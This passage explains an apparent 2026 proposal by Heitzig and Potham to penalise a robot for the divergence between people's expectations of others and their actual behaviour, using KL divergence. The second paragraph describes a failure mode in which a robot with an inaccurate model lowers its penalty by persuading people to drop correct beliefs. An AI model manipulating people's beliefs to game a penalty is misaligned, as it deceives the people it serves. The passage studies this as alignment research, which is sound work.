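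The suggested remedy is to penalise the divergence between what people expect others to do and what those others will in fact do. With KL divergence, the penalty in this example would be infinite, because each person is certain of something false. This is a much better use of the divergence than penalising changes in behaviour, because a true statement can change what someone does by any amount without incurring the penalty. According to the 2026 paper, the robot would also have a reason to share what it knows about how people behave.

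The penalty covers only beliefs about other people, so it would not apply to a false claim of fraud in a savings fund unless the designer included beliefs about funds too. It also relies on the robot's own model to predict what others will do. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce models that are convenient but inaccurate. A robot with such a model would be penalized when people were right and the model was wrong, and it could reduce the penalty by persuading them to give up a correct belief.
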